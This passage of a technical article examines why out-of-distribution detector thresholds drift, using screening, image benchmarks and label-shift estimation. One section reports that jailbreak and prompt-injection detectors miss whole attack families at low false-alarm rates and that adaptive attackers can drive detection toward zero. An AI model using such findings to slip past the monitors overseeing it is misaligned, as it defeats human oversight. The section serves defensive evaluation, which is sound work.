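Tuberculosis is one example, because old lung scars can look like active disease. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI for tuberculosis X-rays, cites a South African evaluation in which one product, at the same threshold, had a specificity of 87.3 percent among people with no history of the disease and 37.3 percent among people with one. The overall false-alarm rate would be 17.7 percent if 10 percent of the people without active tuberculosis had had it before, and 37.7 percent if half had. A district with many former patients probably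 has many current ones too, so the false-alarm rate would tend to rise with prevalence even if specificity within each group stayed the same.

Sensitivity is also an average over different kinds of sick people. Across three tuberculosis products, it was 12 to 17 percentage points lower for patients whose sputum contained too few bacteria to see under a microscope. Clinics mostly see people with symptoms, while community screening also finds early and mild cases, so a threshold that performs well in a clinic can miss a larger share of cases in the community.

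The same pattern also arises because many diseases have no sharp boundary. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models a disease as a continuous trait above a fixed cutoff, as with blood sugar and diabetes. People near the cutoff are the hardest to classify. When the population's average falls, the disease becomes rarer and a larger share of those who have it are just above the cutoff, so sensitivity falls. A larger share of healthy people are far below the cutoff, so specificity rises. In the model, sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30 percent.

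The pattern also appears when researchers compare studies of the same test. Among 23 meta-analyses covering 416 accuracy studies, eight showed a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity, specificity or both. In all eight, specificity was lower at higher prevalence. Sensitivity or specificity changed by as much as 40 percentage points between the lowest and highest prevalence within a single meta-analysis. A later comparison of 6,909 studies also found lower specificity at higher prevalence, along with higher sensitivity. Prevalence tends to vary with the mix of patients, how they reach the clinic and how the study confirms a diagnosis, but it doesn't cause these differences itself.

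A fixed threshold keeps its error rates when only π changes, but π may rarely change alone. If an assistant's share of unsupported questions jumps from 5 to 30 percent, many of the extra questions are probably about something new, and the detection rate measured on the old ones may not apply to them.

### How far the comparison with OOD detection goes

An OOD detector's scores can drift for the same reasons. They also depend on the camera, the processing software and the model version, and any of these can change without the knowledge of whoever set the threshold. The Aberdeen team could trace the jump in call-backs because it knew which machine and software version had produced each image. Recording the same details with every OOD score would make the same kind of diagnosis possible.

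In both fields, information about errors also arrives late. In screening, measured sensitivity depends on how long patients are followed, so two sensitivities are comparable only if they use the same follow-up period. Kelly and colleagues found that the AI's sensitivity on the older mammograms was 54.1 percent when they counted every cancer that came to light within 39 months, and 91.3 percent when they counted only the cancers found at the screening itself. Schurz and colleagues found that the measured sensitivity of radiologists fell from 93 to 33 percent as the follow-up period grew from one year to four, because the longer period includes cancers that were small or absent at the time of the mammogram.

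A human had read every mammogram independently, so the London team could see that the AI's call-back rate was higher than the first reader's on the same women. Without that comparison, a rate of 11 or 12 percent could have meant that more women had suspicious mammograms. Most systems with an OOD detector process too many inputs for a person to check them all, but checking a small random sample could serve the same purpose.

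Screening also benefits from the low prevalence of cancer, an advantage that OOD detection doesn't always share. When most inputs are OOD, as in the chatbot test set that Zaera and colleagues used, most flags from a reasonable detector are correct, so the flag rate is a poor measure of false alarms.

The comparison between screening and OOD detection is weakest for misses. Breast cancer is a defined disease, and pathologists can determine whether a woman has it. Next year's cancers will mostly resemble this year's, apart from changes in disease spectrum, so a program can use past cancers to estimate how many it will miss. OOD inputs have only their unfamiliarity in common, and missed ones often go undiscovered. A detector that caught 95 percent of last year's OOD inputs may catch almost none of a kind that first appears this year.

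## What happens to a frozen threshold when the kinds of input change

A frozen threshold's error rates can change just because a batch has more of one kind of input and less of another, even if π stays the same and each kind scores exactly as before.

### Two weighted averages

The tuberculosis example treated the false-alarm rate as an average over kinds of healthy people. The same holds for kinds of ID input, and the detection rate is a similar average over kinds of OOD input:

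detection rate = v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + …

Here v₁ is the fraction of OOD inputs of the first kind, and d₁ is the detection rate for that kind. Suppose a detector flags 3 percent of sharp ID photographs and 13 percent of blurred ones, and detects 40 percent of near-OOD inputs and 95 percent of far-OOD inputs.

| | First mix | Overall rate | Second mix | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms (sharp : blurred) | 80 : 20 | 5% | 50 : 50 | 8% |
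| Detections (near : far) | 20 : 80 | 84% | 80 : 20 | 51% |

The size of each change depends on the share of inputs that moved and the gap between the separate rates. Moving 30 percent of the ID inputs from sharp to blurred, where the false-alarm rates differ by 10 points, raises the overall false-alarm rate by 3 points. Moving 60 percent of the OOD inputs from far to near, where the detection rates differ by 55 points, lowers the overall detection rate by 33 points. No mix of sharp and blurred photographs can push the overall false-alarm rate above 13 percent, but that limit may not hold for a kind of photograph that nobody has measured.

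The two changes can also offset each other in the flag rate. If π is 10 percent and both mixes change at once, the flag rate goes from 12.9 to 12.3 percent, which looks like an ordinary fluctuation, but precision falls from 65 to 41 percent.

A pure prevalence shift doesn't change the AUROC, but a change in the mix of ID or OOD kinds can. The AUROC is also a weighted average, taken over every pairing of an ID kind with an OOD kind, so a published AUROC is specific to the mix of pictures in that test.

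### Familiar objects in unfamiliar pictures

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, measured how a frozen threshold performs on familiar objects in other kinds of picture. They used the top-probability score of Hendrycks and Gimpel, set the threshold to accept 95 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, and applied it to four other collections that show the same classes. They tested two classifiers, a standard ResNet-50 (a widely used image network) and a ResNet-50 from CLIP (a model trained on much more varied pictures).

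| Pictures of familiar classes | ResNet-50: correct | ResNet-50: flagged | CLIP: correct | CLIP: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs, collected the same way | 72.4% | 6.1% | 59.5% | 4.6% |
| Art, cartoons and other renditions | 36.2% | 28.4% | 60.6% | 7.7% |
| Sketches | 24.1% | 34.3% | 35.5% | 21.6% |
| Photographs chosen to fool a ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 18.5% | 22.8% | 10.5% |

New photographs hardly changed the false-alarm rate, while sketches raised it about sevenfold for the standard classifier. If sketches replaced a tenth of the ordinary photographs, the overall rate would rise from 5 percent to about 8 percent with the standard classifier and to 6.7 percent with CLIP. The drift depends on both the classifier and the pictures, so builders can't use one figure for sketches across all classifiers.

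OpenOOD v1.5 has a larger test of this type, which Zhang and colleagues call full-spectrum detection. It keeps the OOD datasets of the standard ImageNet test and adds three kinds of shifted pictures to the ID side: the renditions and the new photographs from the table above, and a sample of 10,000 pictures with 15 types of artificial damage, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors dropped by more than 10 points. The top-probability baseline's AUROC fell from 76.0 to 60.8 percent on near-OOD inputs and from 85.2 to 72.3 percent on far-OOD inputs.

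The baseline did worse on the shifted pictures than the averages suggest. Shifted pictures make up a little over half of the ID side, so an overall AUROC of 60.8 percent implies about 47 percent for shifted pictures against near-OOD ones. The detector tended to score familiar objects in odd pictures as slightly less familiar than new objects in normal photographs, and no threshold can fix that. The proportions come from the sizes of the datasets and don't represent any particular use, so the overall figure would be higher in a stream with fewer shifted pictures.

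Some detectors lost less AUROC. MOS, which sorts the classes into groups before it scores an input, fell from 72.9 to 66.2 percent on near-OOD inputs. Training the classifier on randomly altered pictures also helped. One such method raised the full-spectrum AUROC of SHE from 61.2 to 69.7 percent on near-OOD inputs, although it stayed at 83 percent on far-OOD ones. The test is still in use, and newer detectors don't necessarily do better on it. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that its new method performed about as well as similar ones and worse than an older one, ASH-S.

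In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) investigated why style has so much influence. They collected 31,807 pictures from 637 unfamiliar classes, all from the same source as the ordinary ImageNet photographs, so that class would be almost the only difference. They compared these with renditions of familiar classes, using a separate network to match the two sets by visual distance from the in-distribution photographs. At similar distances, several newer detectors responded more strongly to a familiar object in an unusual style than to a new object in an ordinary photograph. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged but lowered the picture's familiarity ranking by 38 to 40 percent for two detectors.

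### Which unfamiliar inputs arrive

A change in the mix of near and far OOD inputs matters more when a detector's performance on the two differs more, and a better detector can have a wider gap. In Zhang and colleagues' standard ImageNet test, the top-probability baseline had an AUROC of 76.0 percent on near-OOD inputs and 85.2 percent on far-OOD inputs. ASH, the best detector that needed no special training, had 78.2 and 95.7 percent. Its lead over the baseline therefore ranges from about 2 points when all the OOD inputs are near to more than 10 when all are far. Zhang and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD data.

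The "near" category is itself a mixture of classes. In the NINCO tests of Bitterwolf and colleagues, the best detector's average miss rate of 27.5 percent weights all 64 classes equally. Besides the fur seals and donuts, the detector missed 91 percent of cat-faced spiders, 73 percent of chicken quesadillas and 69 percent of plates of spaghetti bolognese, which it tended to confuse with barn spiders, burritos and carbonara, respectively. If half of the OOD pictures were donuts and the other half followed the average mix, the miss rate would be about 56 percent.

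Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution of miss rates over classes, along with the individual results. In one of their comparisons, replacing the top probability with the classifier's largest raw output cut the average miss rate by more than 10 points for one image classifier. The average doesn't show that nearly all of that gain came from the easier classes, and that the two scores did about equally well on the hardest ones. Someone who expects mostly hard OOD inputs would gain little by switching.

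The NINCO evaluation also included 17 "unit tests" made of very simple artificial pictures. One detector that beat the baseline on the NINCO photographs accepted every all-black picture, while the baseline flagged every one. A broken or covered camera can fill a batch with all-black pictures. The detector's miss rate on OOD inputs would then approach 100 percent, a failure that could not have been predicted from its average on photographs.

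### The dispute over blurred but familiar pictures

Zhang and colleagues count a flag on a blurry dog as an error because a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't call the dog something new. They add that a flag usually stops the classifier from answering, which wastes any ability it has to cope with blur. *COOkeD* also treats such pictures as ID because the classifier should be able to handle them. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues instead that a detector should catch these shifts because they can make the classifier's answers unreliable.

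The choice changes the threshold. In the running example, suppose that a fifth of all pictures of familiar objects are blurred, and that blur adds 1 to the average score. Builders who count blurred pictures as OOD calibrate on sharp ones and keep the threshold of 1.645. For builders who count them as ID, that threshold gives 9.2 percent false alarms, and they have to raise it to 2.0 to get back to 5 percent. This raises the miss rate for unfamiliar objects from 24.9 to 30.9 percent. At the higher threshold, 2.3 percent of the sharp pictures and 15.9 percent of the blurred ones still cause false alarms.

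Averly and Chao reject both answers. In their model-specific definition, the detector should accept an input if the deployed classifier labels it correctly and flag it otherwise. It should therefore flag any ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong, as well as every input from an unfamiliar class, since the classifier has no correct label to give. The same sketch can be acceptable with one classifier but not another. Accepting all shifted pictures makes sense only if the classifier gets them all right, and rejecting them all only if it gets them all wrong.

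In the full-spectrum test, the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2 to 54.4 percent, which implies about 35 percent accuracy on the shifted pictures alone. Accepting all the shifted pictures, as that test requires, would let through nearly two wrong labels for every right one, while rejecting them all would discard the roughly one third that the classifier labeled correctly.

For the sketches and the standard ResNet-50, the three definitions give very different verdicts on the same threshold:

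| How sketches count | Errors | Share of sketches |
|---|---|---|
| All ID | flagged sketches | 34.3% |
| All OOD | accepted sketches | 65.7% |
| By the classifier's answer | accepted with a wrong label, or flagged with a right one | at least 41.6% |

The last figure is a minimum because the detector accepted 65.7 percent of the sketches and the classifier labeled only 24.1 percent of them all correctly. Even if the detector accepted every correctly labeled sketch, it also accepted wrongly labeled ones amounting to 41.6 percent of all the sketches.

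Under the model-specific definition, builders remove misclassified images from the calibration set before setting the threshold. These images tend to have high scores, so the threshold drops and the detector flags more inputs of every kind. In Averly and Chao's experiments with the top-probability score and the standard ResNet-50, this lowered the average miss rate over eight datasets of unfamiliar classes from 66 to 49 percent. The detector also flagged about 13 percent of ordinary photographs instead of 5 percent, but the classifier had mislabeled about 70 percent of those flagged photographs, so most of the flags were useful.

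Which detector scores better can depend on which inputs count as ID. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) independently proposed nearly the same rule and compared the top-probability baseline with GradNorm, a detector that uses the classifier's gradients. When all ordinary photographs counted as ID, the baseline's ID-positive FPR95 was 27.5 percent worse than GradNorm's. When only the correctly classified ones counted, it was 16.6 percent better. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the newer detectors had improved on older benchmarks by accepting more of the misclassified ID pictures, without getting better at catching OOD ones.

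The model-specific rule also has drawbacks. Every new version of the classifier changes which test images count as OOD, so miss rates from two versions aren't directly comparable. An image the classifier labels correctly by luck counts as one it can handle. A change of style also becomes partly a prevalence shift. For the standard ResNet-50, about 24 percent of ordinary photographs and 76 percent of sketches would count as OOD, so replacing a tenth of the photographs with sketches would raise π from 24 to 29 percent.

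The rule suits systems that flag inputs to prevent wrong answers, which probably covers most safety uses. It works less well for systems that look for new classes, such as one that collects pictures for its next round of training, because a sketch of a dog that the classifier mislabels doesn't show a new class.

### Detectors for malicious prompts

Detectors for malicious prompts often get their thresholds the same way, from normal inputs alone. Harmless prompts count as ID inputs and attacks as OOD inputs. *Beyond AUROC*, the November 2026 study of jailbreak detectors, tested four detectors that use a language model's internal signals, along with a simple check of how predictable the wording is. The tests covered four open chat models and twelve families of attack.

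The study first set each threshold to give 5 percent false alarms on 200 prompts from a curated collection of instructions. It then measured the false-alarm rate on 500 harmless prompts from real users. For one detector, MTK, the rate was between 11.6 and 27.2 percent. The study then reset the thresholds using about 1,000 other prompts from real users. The table gives MTK's results, and its last two columns cover a single attack family.

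| Chat model | False alarms, curated threshold | False alarms, after reset | Average detection, after reset | One family: AUROC | One family: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57.0% | 94.2% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74.2% | 91.8% | 0.2% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 60.8% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55.4% | 85.0% | 2.6% |

Sampling error doesn't explain the high rates in the second column. With 200 calibration inputs, sampling error alone would usually leave the false-alarm rate below about 8.4 percent, and resetting MTK's threshold on equally small samples of real prompts still improved its results. Obvious attacks among the "harmless" prompts don't explain the high rates either, since removing prompts with explicit signs of an attack from a second collection of real prompts made little difference.

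MTK scores a prompt by comparing it with stored examples, some of which come from the same curated collection as the calibration prompts, so the calibration prompts look especially normal. This explains part of the gap, just as it does for the gap between training and test data. But the wording check has no stored examples, and its false-alarm rate was between 12.2 and 17.4 percent, apparently because real users write differently from the people who compose instruction datasets. Thresholds also carried over better between the two collections of real prompts than from the curated one, though not perfectly.

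Resetting the threshold restored the false-alarm rate but showed how much of the earlier detection had depended on the extra false alarms. On Llama-2, MTK caught an average of 96.5 percent of attacks with the curated threshold and 57 percent after the reset. A paper that reported detection at the first threshold and assumed 5 percent false alarms would have overstated how many attacks the detector catches at that false-alarm rate.

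An AUROC of 91.8 percent is compatible with detecting only 0.2 percent of the attacks in the family. Suppose every attack in the family got the same score, and 8.2 percent of harmless prompts scored higher. The AUROC would be 91.8 percent, but any threshold with a false-alarm rate below 8.2 percent would miss the whole family. If the two sets of scores instead followed bell curves of equal width with the same AUROC, the detector would catch about 63 percent of the attacks at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, so detection depends heavily on how the scores are distributed. On Llama-2, detection of this family rose from 11.4 to 100 percent as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4 to 7.6 percent. When detection rises this steeply, a small error in the threshold can decide whether the detector catches most of a family or hardly any of it.

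The problem affects more than one family and more than one detector. Of the 16 pairings of an internal-signal detector with a chat model, 11 had at least one sizable family with an AUROC of 85 percent or more and detection below 20 percent. With a stricter target of 1 percent false alarms, none of these detectors averaged more than 41.6 percent detection, although their average AUROCs reached as high as 96.2 percent. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) studied detectors for a related type of attack and also found that results depended heavily on the threshold. The best detector varied by test set, and a simple model based on word use stayed competitive on one of the harder sets.

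The average over twelve families reflects only one possible mix of attacks. On Llama-3, the average detection rate of 74.2 percent would fall to about 41 percent if half of all attacks came from the family in the table and the rest were spread evenly over the other eleven. An attacker can deliberately choose the inputs a detector handles worst, unlike shifts caused by weather or cameras. *Beyond AUROC* considered only attackers who reuse published attacks without adapting them to the detector, so its averages may be optimistic for a system under deliberate attack.

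Builders can try to improve detection of a family the detector misses, but this can reduce detection of other families. The study replaced 200 of MTK's 800 stored malicious examples with ones resembling the missed family, then reset the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2 to 100 percent, while the average for the other eleven fell from 78.5 to 72.7 percent. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the targeted family from 43.8 to 32.4 percent, averaged over several runs, and the average for the other eleven from 47.2 to 9.5 percent.

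## Telling a changed share from a drifted threshold

Without labels, an operator can see how many inputs the detector flags but not how many of those flags are correct. The flag rate depends on the OOD share, the false-alarm rate and the detection rate, so a change in any of them can change it.

In the running example with an OOD share of 1 percent, the threshold of 1.645 flags 5.7 percent of inputs. Suppose the flag rate rises to 10.4 percent. The OOD share may have risen to 7.7 percent, or it may still be 1 percent while every ID score has risen by 0.35, perhaps because of a new camera. The table gives the expected counts for 10,000 inputs.

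| | Before | Larger OOD share | Drifted ID scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD share | 1% | 7.7% | 1% |
| Flag rate | 5.7% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Detections | 75 | 578 | 75 |
| False alarms | 495 | 461 | 967 |
| Misses | 25 | 192 | 25 |
| Precision | 13% | 56% | 7% |

If the OOD share has grown, the threshold works as well as before and the operator needs more reviewers. If the ID scores have drifted, extra reviewers would spend all their time on false alarms, and the operator should raise the threshold by 0.35 instead. Raising the threshold when the share has grown would increase misses from 192 to 237.

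*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a pneumonia classifier that labels about 0.1 percent of patients positive for several months, then 5 percent in one week of January. Either an outbreak or a change in the X-ray machine could explain the jump. Most operators, unlike the London mammography team, have no human reader's rate for comparison.

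### Two worlds with the same scores

Balachandran's July 2026 paper also proves that, in the worst case, no analysis of unlabeled scores can tell the two explanations apart. Suppose the target false-alarm rate is 10 percent, and the threshold is set so that 10 percent of the original ID scores lie above it. A batch of 1,000 inputs then arrives from one of two worlds:

- **Contamination.** The ID scores have not changed, but 50 of the inputs are OOD, and their scores are distributed exactly like the ID scores above the threshold. Those 50 and 95 of the 950 ID inputs score above the threshold, 145 in all.
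- **Drift.** There are no OOD inputs, but more of the ID inputs now have high scores, so 145 of the 1,000 are above the threshold.

The scores have the same distribution in both worlds, so a rule that sees only unlabeled scores has to treat both worlds alike. In the drift world, every flag is a false alarm. To stay within 10 percent, the rule has to raise the threshold until only 100 of the 145 inputs are above it, or 69 percent. In the contamination world, the higher threshold also keeps only 69 percent of the OOD inputs, because their scores are spread out like those of the ID inputs around them. In general:

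highest guaranteed detection rate = α / [π + α(1 − π)]

Here α is the target false-alarm rate, and the denominator is the share of all inputs that score above the original threshold. With α at 10 percent, the ceiling is 92 percent when 1 percent of inputs are OOD, 69 percent when 5 percent are, and 53 percent when 10 percent are. An operator who knew that the extra high scores came from OOD inputs could leave the threshold alone and catch all of them.

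The ceiling applies only to rules that must keep false alarms within the target even if the ID scores drift. A rule designed for no drift can detect every OOD input in the contamination world, but its false-alarm rate in the drift world is 14.5 percent. The ceiling is also a worst case. In the running example, 31 percent of OOD inputs but almost no ID inputs score above 4, so the two kinds of change affect the scores differently.

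An attacker could try to cause the worst case. Balachandran simulated an attacker who shifts the features of each OOD input toward the nearest stored ID example. One detector's detection rate fell from 61.5 percent to 21.6 percent when the features moved a quarter of the way, and to 4.1 percent when they moved halfway. Its false-alarm rate stayed below the target throughout, so a team that monitored only false alarms would have missed the drop in detection.

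### What an operator can assume instead

The simplest approach is to assume that the ID scores have not drifted. Any change in the stream then comes from OOD inputs, and the threshold can stay where it is. This assumption is reasonable over a short period with no equipment or software changes, but not in the week after a camera upgrade.

*Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) allows the ID part to change but assumes that the new class is perfectly separable from the familiar ones, and that every kind of familiar input in the new data also occurred in the training data, though perhaps in different proportions. In one of its examples, the familiar classes are indoor scenes whose subtypes become more or less common, while the new class shows outdoor scenes. These assumptions rule out the contamination world, where OOD inputs overlap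 with ID ones, so an increase in the number of inputs in the ID tail must be due to drift.

These assumptions are plausible for mountains among pictures of shops and offices, but less so for donuts among bagels. A new camera can also break the second assumption by making familiar objects look unlike anything in the training data. Weaker assumptions may not be enough. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that a condition that is sufficient when only the proportions of the familiar classes change is not sufficient when the classes themselves can change. For any algorithm, they can construct a case where it is wrong at least half the time on average, even though a perfect classifier exists.

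### Estimating the OOD share without labels

Several statistical methods estimate π from unlabeled data, and their usual versions assume that the ID distribution is fixed. The table shows the value of π that four of these methods would give in the running example with unlimited data.

| Method | Larger OOD share (true value 7.7%) | Drifted ID scores (true value 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Storey's p-value estimate | 6.7% | 28% |
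| Confusion matrix | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Expectation-maximization | 7.7% | 2.8% |
| Smallest share that fits | 6.8% | 74% |

All four do well when only the share has changed. Under a drift of 0.35, the estimates range from nearly three to more than 70 times the true share.

**Storey's estimate** comes from statistical work on testing many hypotheses at once. It uses p-values like the conformal ones described earlier, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for ID inputs. Half of the ID inputs therefore have a p-value above 0.5, while most OOD inputs have a lower one. If 46.7 percent of a batch is above 0.5, about 93.3 percent of the batch is probably ID. For a general cutoff λ, the estimate is

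π̂ = 1 − (share of inputs with p > λ) / (1 − λ)

*DSDE* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a low λ usually gives more bias and a λ near 1 gives more variance, and that Storey suggested 0.5. At that value, the estimate's standard deviation is about 1/√n, which is one percentage point with 10,000 inputs, so an OOD share of 1 percent is hard to distinguish from zero. *DSDE* applies the formula to the p-values that several models give a single input, so its "proportion" is the share of models that classify that input as OOD, not the OOD share of a batch.

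The estimate is sensitive to drift because it depends on the middle of the ID distribution, where a small shift moves many inputs across the cutoff. After a shift of 0.35, only 36 percent of ID inputs have a p-value above 0.5, and the formula attributes the shortfall from the expected 50 percent to OOD inputs. If the ID scores had moved down instead, the estimate would have been too low or even negative.

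Balachandran uses the upward bias as a safety margin when correcting thresholds for contamination, since overestimating π gives a stricter threshold and fewer false alarms. The margin is reliable only if drift raises the estimate by at least as much as OOD inputs with high p-values lower it. Nobody can check this without labels, because of the two-world result.

**The confusion-matrix method** of Lipton and colleagues solves the flag-rate formula for π:

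π̂ = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the running example, this is (10.4 − 5)/(75.1 − 5), or 7.7 percent. The paper gives a version for any number of classes, and epidemiologists described a forerunner in 1966. The method requires that each class look the same as before, that the labeled data include every class, and that the classifier's outputs differ enough between classes. It doesn't need accurate or calibrated probabilities, because it measures the classifier's error rates and corrects for them.

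For OOD detection, the second requirement is the hardest to meet. The detection rate of 75.1 percent comes from labeled OOD inputs, and the rate may be different for new kinds of OOD input. If the detector caught only 40 percent of the new kinds, a flag rate of 10.4 percent would mean an OOD share of about 15 percent. Drift in the ID scores also causes errors, because the method estimates π from the flag rate alone and so counts the whole rise as a rise in π.

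Lipton and colleagues suggest a check that uses more of the data. The operator reweights the old labeled data to match the estimated shares and compares the result with the new unlabeled inputs. In the running example, if the OOD share were 7.7 percent, 53 percent of inputs would score above 0 and 2.4 percent above 4. In the drifted stream, 64 percent score above 0 and 0.3 percent above 4, a difference that would be easy to detect with 1,000 inputs. A mismatch like this shows that the share isn't the only thing that changed, but a match is weaker evidence, because in the two-world case the data match perfectly under either explanation.

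**Expectation-maximization** uses each input's score instead of only whether the detector flags it. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, applied it to classifiers that give a probability for each class. For two classes, it works as follows:

1. Start with a guess for π, such as the OOD share in the training data.
2. Calculate each new input's probability of being OOD if that guess were correct.
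3. Average these probabilities to get a new guess, and repeat until it stops changing.

With r(x) as the likelihood ratio from the cost rule, each round calculates

new π = average of [π · r(x)] / [π · r(x) + 1 − π]

r(x) is a calibrated classifier's odds that x is OOD, divided by the odds of OOD in its training data. This method therefore also needs labeled OOD examples. It is less affected by drift in the running example because most of the shifted ID inputs still have ordinary scores, whereas a large OOD share would produce many more scores above 4, but a different kind of drift could cause larger errors.

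Saerens and colleagues compared expectation-maximization with the confusion matrix method on artificial data, using a neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When the true share of one class was 10 percent, expectation-maximization estimated 14.7 percent and the confusion matrix 18.1 percent. On three medical datasets with a true share of 20 percent, expectation-maximization estimated 24.8, 18.0 and 24.6 percent, and the confusion matrix 31.3, 26.2 and 21.5 percent. The comparison probably favors expectation-maximization, because Saerens and colleagues calculated the confusion matrix on the network's training data, which understates its error rates, whereas Lipton and colleagues use held-out data. Errors of several percentage points are tolerable when the true share is 20 percent, but they would make an estimate of a 1 percent share useless.

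**Mixture-proportion estimation** needs only ID data and the unlabeled batch. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, point out that π isn't uniquely determined in this setting, even with unlimited data. If a batch fits an OOD share of 5 percent, it also fits 10 percent, with half of the "OOD" inputs looking exactly like ID ones. They therefore estimate the smallest share that could explain the difference between the batch and the ID data. Any threshold gives a lower bound on it:

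π ≥ 1 − (1 − flag rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

If a detector flags 10.4 percent of inputs and its false-alarm rate is still 5 percent, at least 5.7 percent of the inputs are OOD. Storey's estimate at λ = 0.5 is the same calculation with the threshold lowered to the median ID score.

The smallest share equals the true one only if the OOD distribution contains no hidden portion of the ID distribution, a condition called irreducibility. According to *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013), two bell curves with different means meet this condition if the ID curve is at least as wide as the OOD curve. In the running example the OOD curve is wider, and about 11 percent of it could be counted as ID, so the table shows 6.8 percent instead of 7.7. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) offers a more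 general condition and a way to adapt existing estimators to it.

Blanchard and colleagues also prove that no useful upper bound on π can hold for every possible pair of distributions, because OOD inputs can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from ID ones. Without assumptions about what OOD inputs look like, an operator can therefore gather evidence that a batch contains some, but not that it contains few. Even the lower bound requires a fixed ID distribution. Under drift, the method attributes every difference from the old ID data to OOD inputs, which leads to the 74 percent in the table. That figure depends on extremely low scores that are rare in both distributions, so a realistic sample would give a smaller percentage.

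Newer methods relax some of these assumptions. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) lets the proportions of the familiar classes change, as when an assistant gets more questions about banking and fewer about travel. It still assumes that each familiar class looks the same as before, which would be false if a new camera changed how the images look. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), Yunrui Zhang and colleagues report better estimates than expectation-maximization-type methods on two image collections, but they also assume that the classes themselves don't change.

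*Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Zhang, Deng and Zheng, 2023) estimates a detector's performance directly from unlabeled scores. It splits the scores of a mixed test set into two groups, measures the distance between them, and uses a regression fitted on 150 OOD datasets to predict FPR95 or AUROC from that distance. On 50 other datasets, the predictions for the top-probability baseline had a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points. The best version of the method takes the shape of the ID score distribution from held-out training data, so drift can make its predictions wrong. Its distance measure tracked performance well only when the ratio of ID to OOD inputs was between 1:10 and 10:1, which excludes an OOD share of 1 percent.

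### Checking a random sample by hand

Labeling a few inputs above the original threshold can quickly distinguish a changed share from a drifted threshold. In the two-world example, all 145 of these inputs are ID in the drift world, but 50 of them are OOD in the contamination world. If an operator checks ten of them at random in the contamination world, the chance that all ten are ID is about 1.2 percent.

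Many operators already have labels like these, because reviewers check the flagged inputs. In the running example, precision rises from 13 to 56 percent if the OOD share has grown and falls to 7 percent if the ID scores have drifted. Among 20 flags chosen at random, a reviewer would expect about 11 OOD inputs in the first case and one or two in the second.

Flags alone don't reveal the misses, however, so a full audit also needs a sample of unflagged inputs. Suppose a batch of 10,000 has 1,040 flagged inputs and 8,960 unflagged ones. The operator draws one in five of the flagged inputs and one in 20 of the others, which makes 656 to label. Each flagged input in the sample then stands for five inputs in the batch, and each unflagged one stands for 20. Saerens and colleagues mention weights of this kind, inversely proportional to the chance of selection, as the usual solution in survey statistics.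 Typical results would be:

| | Larger OOD share | Drifted ID scores |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged sample | 116 OOD, 92 ID | 15 OOD, 193 ID |
| Unflagged sample | 10 OOD, 438 ID | 1 OOD, 447 ID |
| Estimated OOD share | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Estimated false-alarm rate | 5.0% | 9.7% |
| Estimated detection rate | 74% | 79% |

For the larger OOD share, the estimated number of false alarms is 92 × 5 = 460, and the estimated number of ID inputs is 460 + 438 × 20 = 9,220, so the estimated false-alarm rate is 5 percent. Without the weights, the rate would appear to be 92/530, or 17 percent, because the sample heavily overrepresents flagged inputs.

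If the operator only wants to know whether the false-alarm rate has changed, a simple random sample is enough. At a rate of 5 percent, 200 verified ID inputs contain 10 false alarms on average, and the estimated rate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. A rise to 10 percent is about three standard errors. An operator who investigates whenever the sample contains 17 or more false alarms would do so about 2 percent of the time if the rate were still 5 percent, and about 80 percent of the time if it had doubled. The 200 have to come from all ID inputs, flagged and unflagged, because a sample of accepted inputs contains no false alarms, however high the rate is.

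These percentages apply to a single check with a sample size fixed in advance. Checking again after every new label and stopping at the first alarming result will produce more false alarms. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) describes a test for confirming that a correction for changed class shares is right, and this test allows repeated checks.

Estimating the miss rate takes many more labels when OOD inputs are rare. In the drifted batch, only about 25 of the 8,960 unflagged inputs are OOD. A sample of 448 contains none of them nearly 30 percent of the time, and the estimated detection rate is then 100 percent. To find ten misses, the operator would have to label about 3,600 unflagged inputs. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold can reduce the work if misses are more common there, as long as each input's weight reflects its chance of selection. But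 some of the sample should still come from the lowest scores, because a new kind of OOD input could score as low as typical in-distribution inputs.

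## Resetting the threshold during deployment

An operator who suspects that a threshold has drifted can reset it with unlabeled scores alone, with an estimate of the OOD share, or with labels from reviewers. Some detectors also adjust their scores as they run. If the operator knows the cause of the drift, such as a new scanner, a separate threshold for that scanner is usually simpler than any of these methods.

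### Flagging a fixed share of each batch

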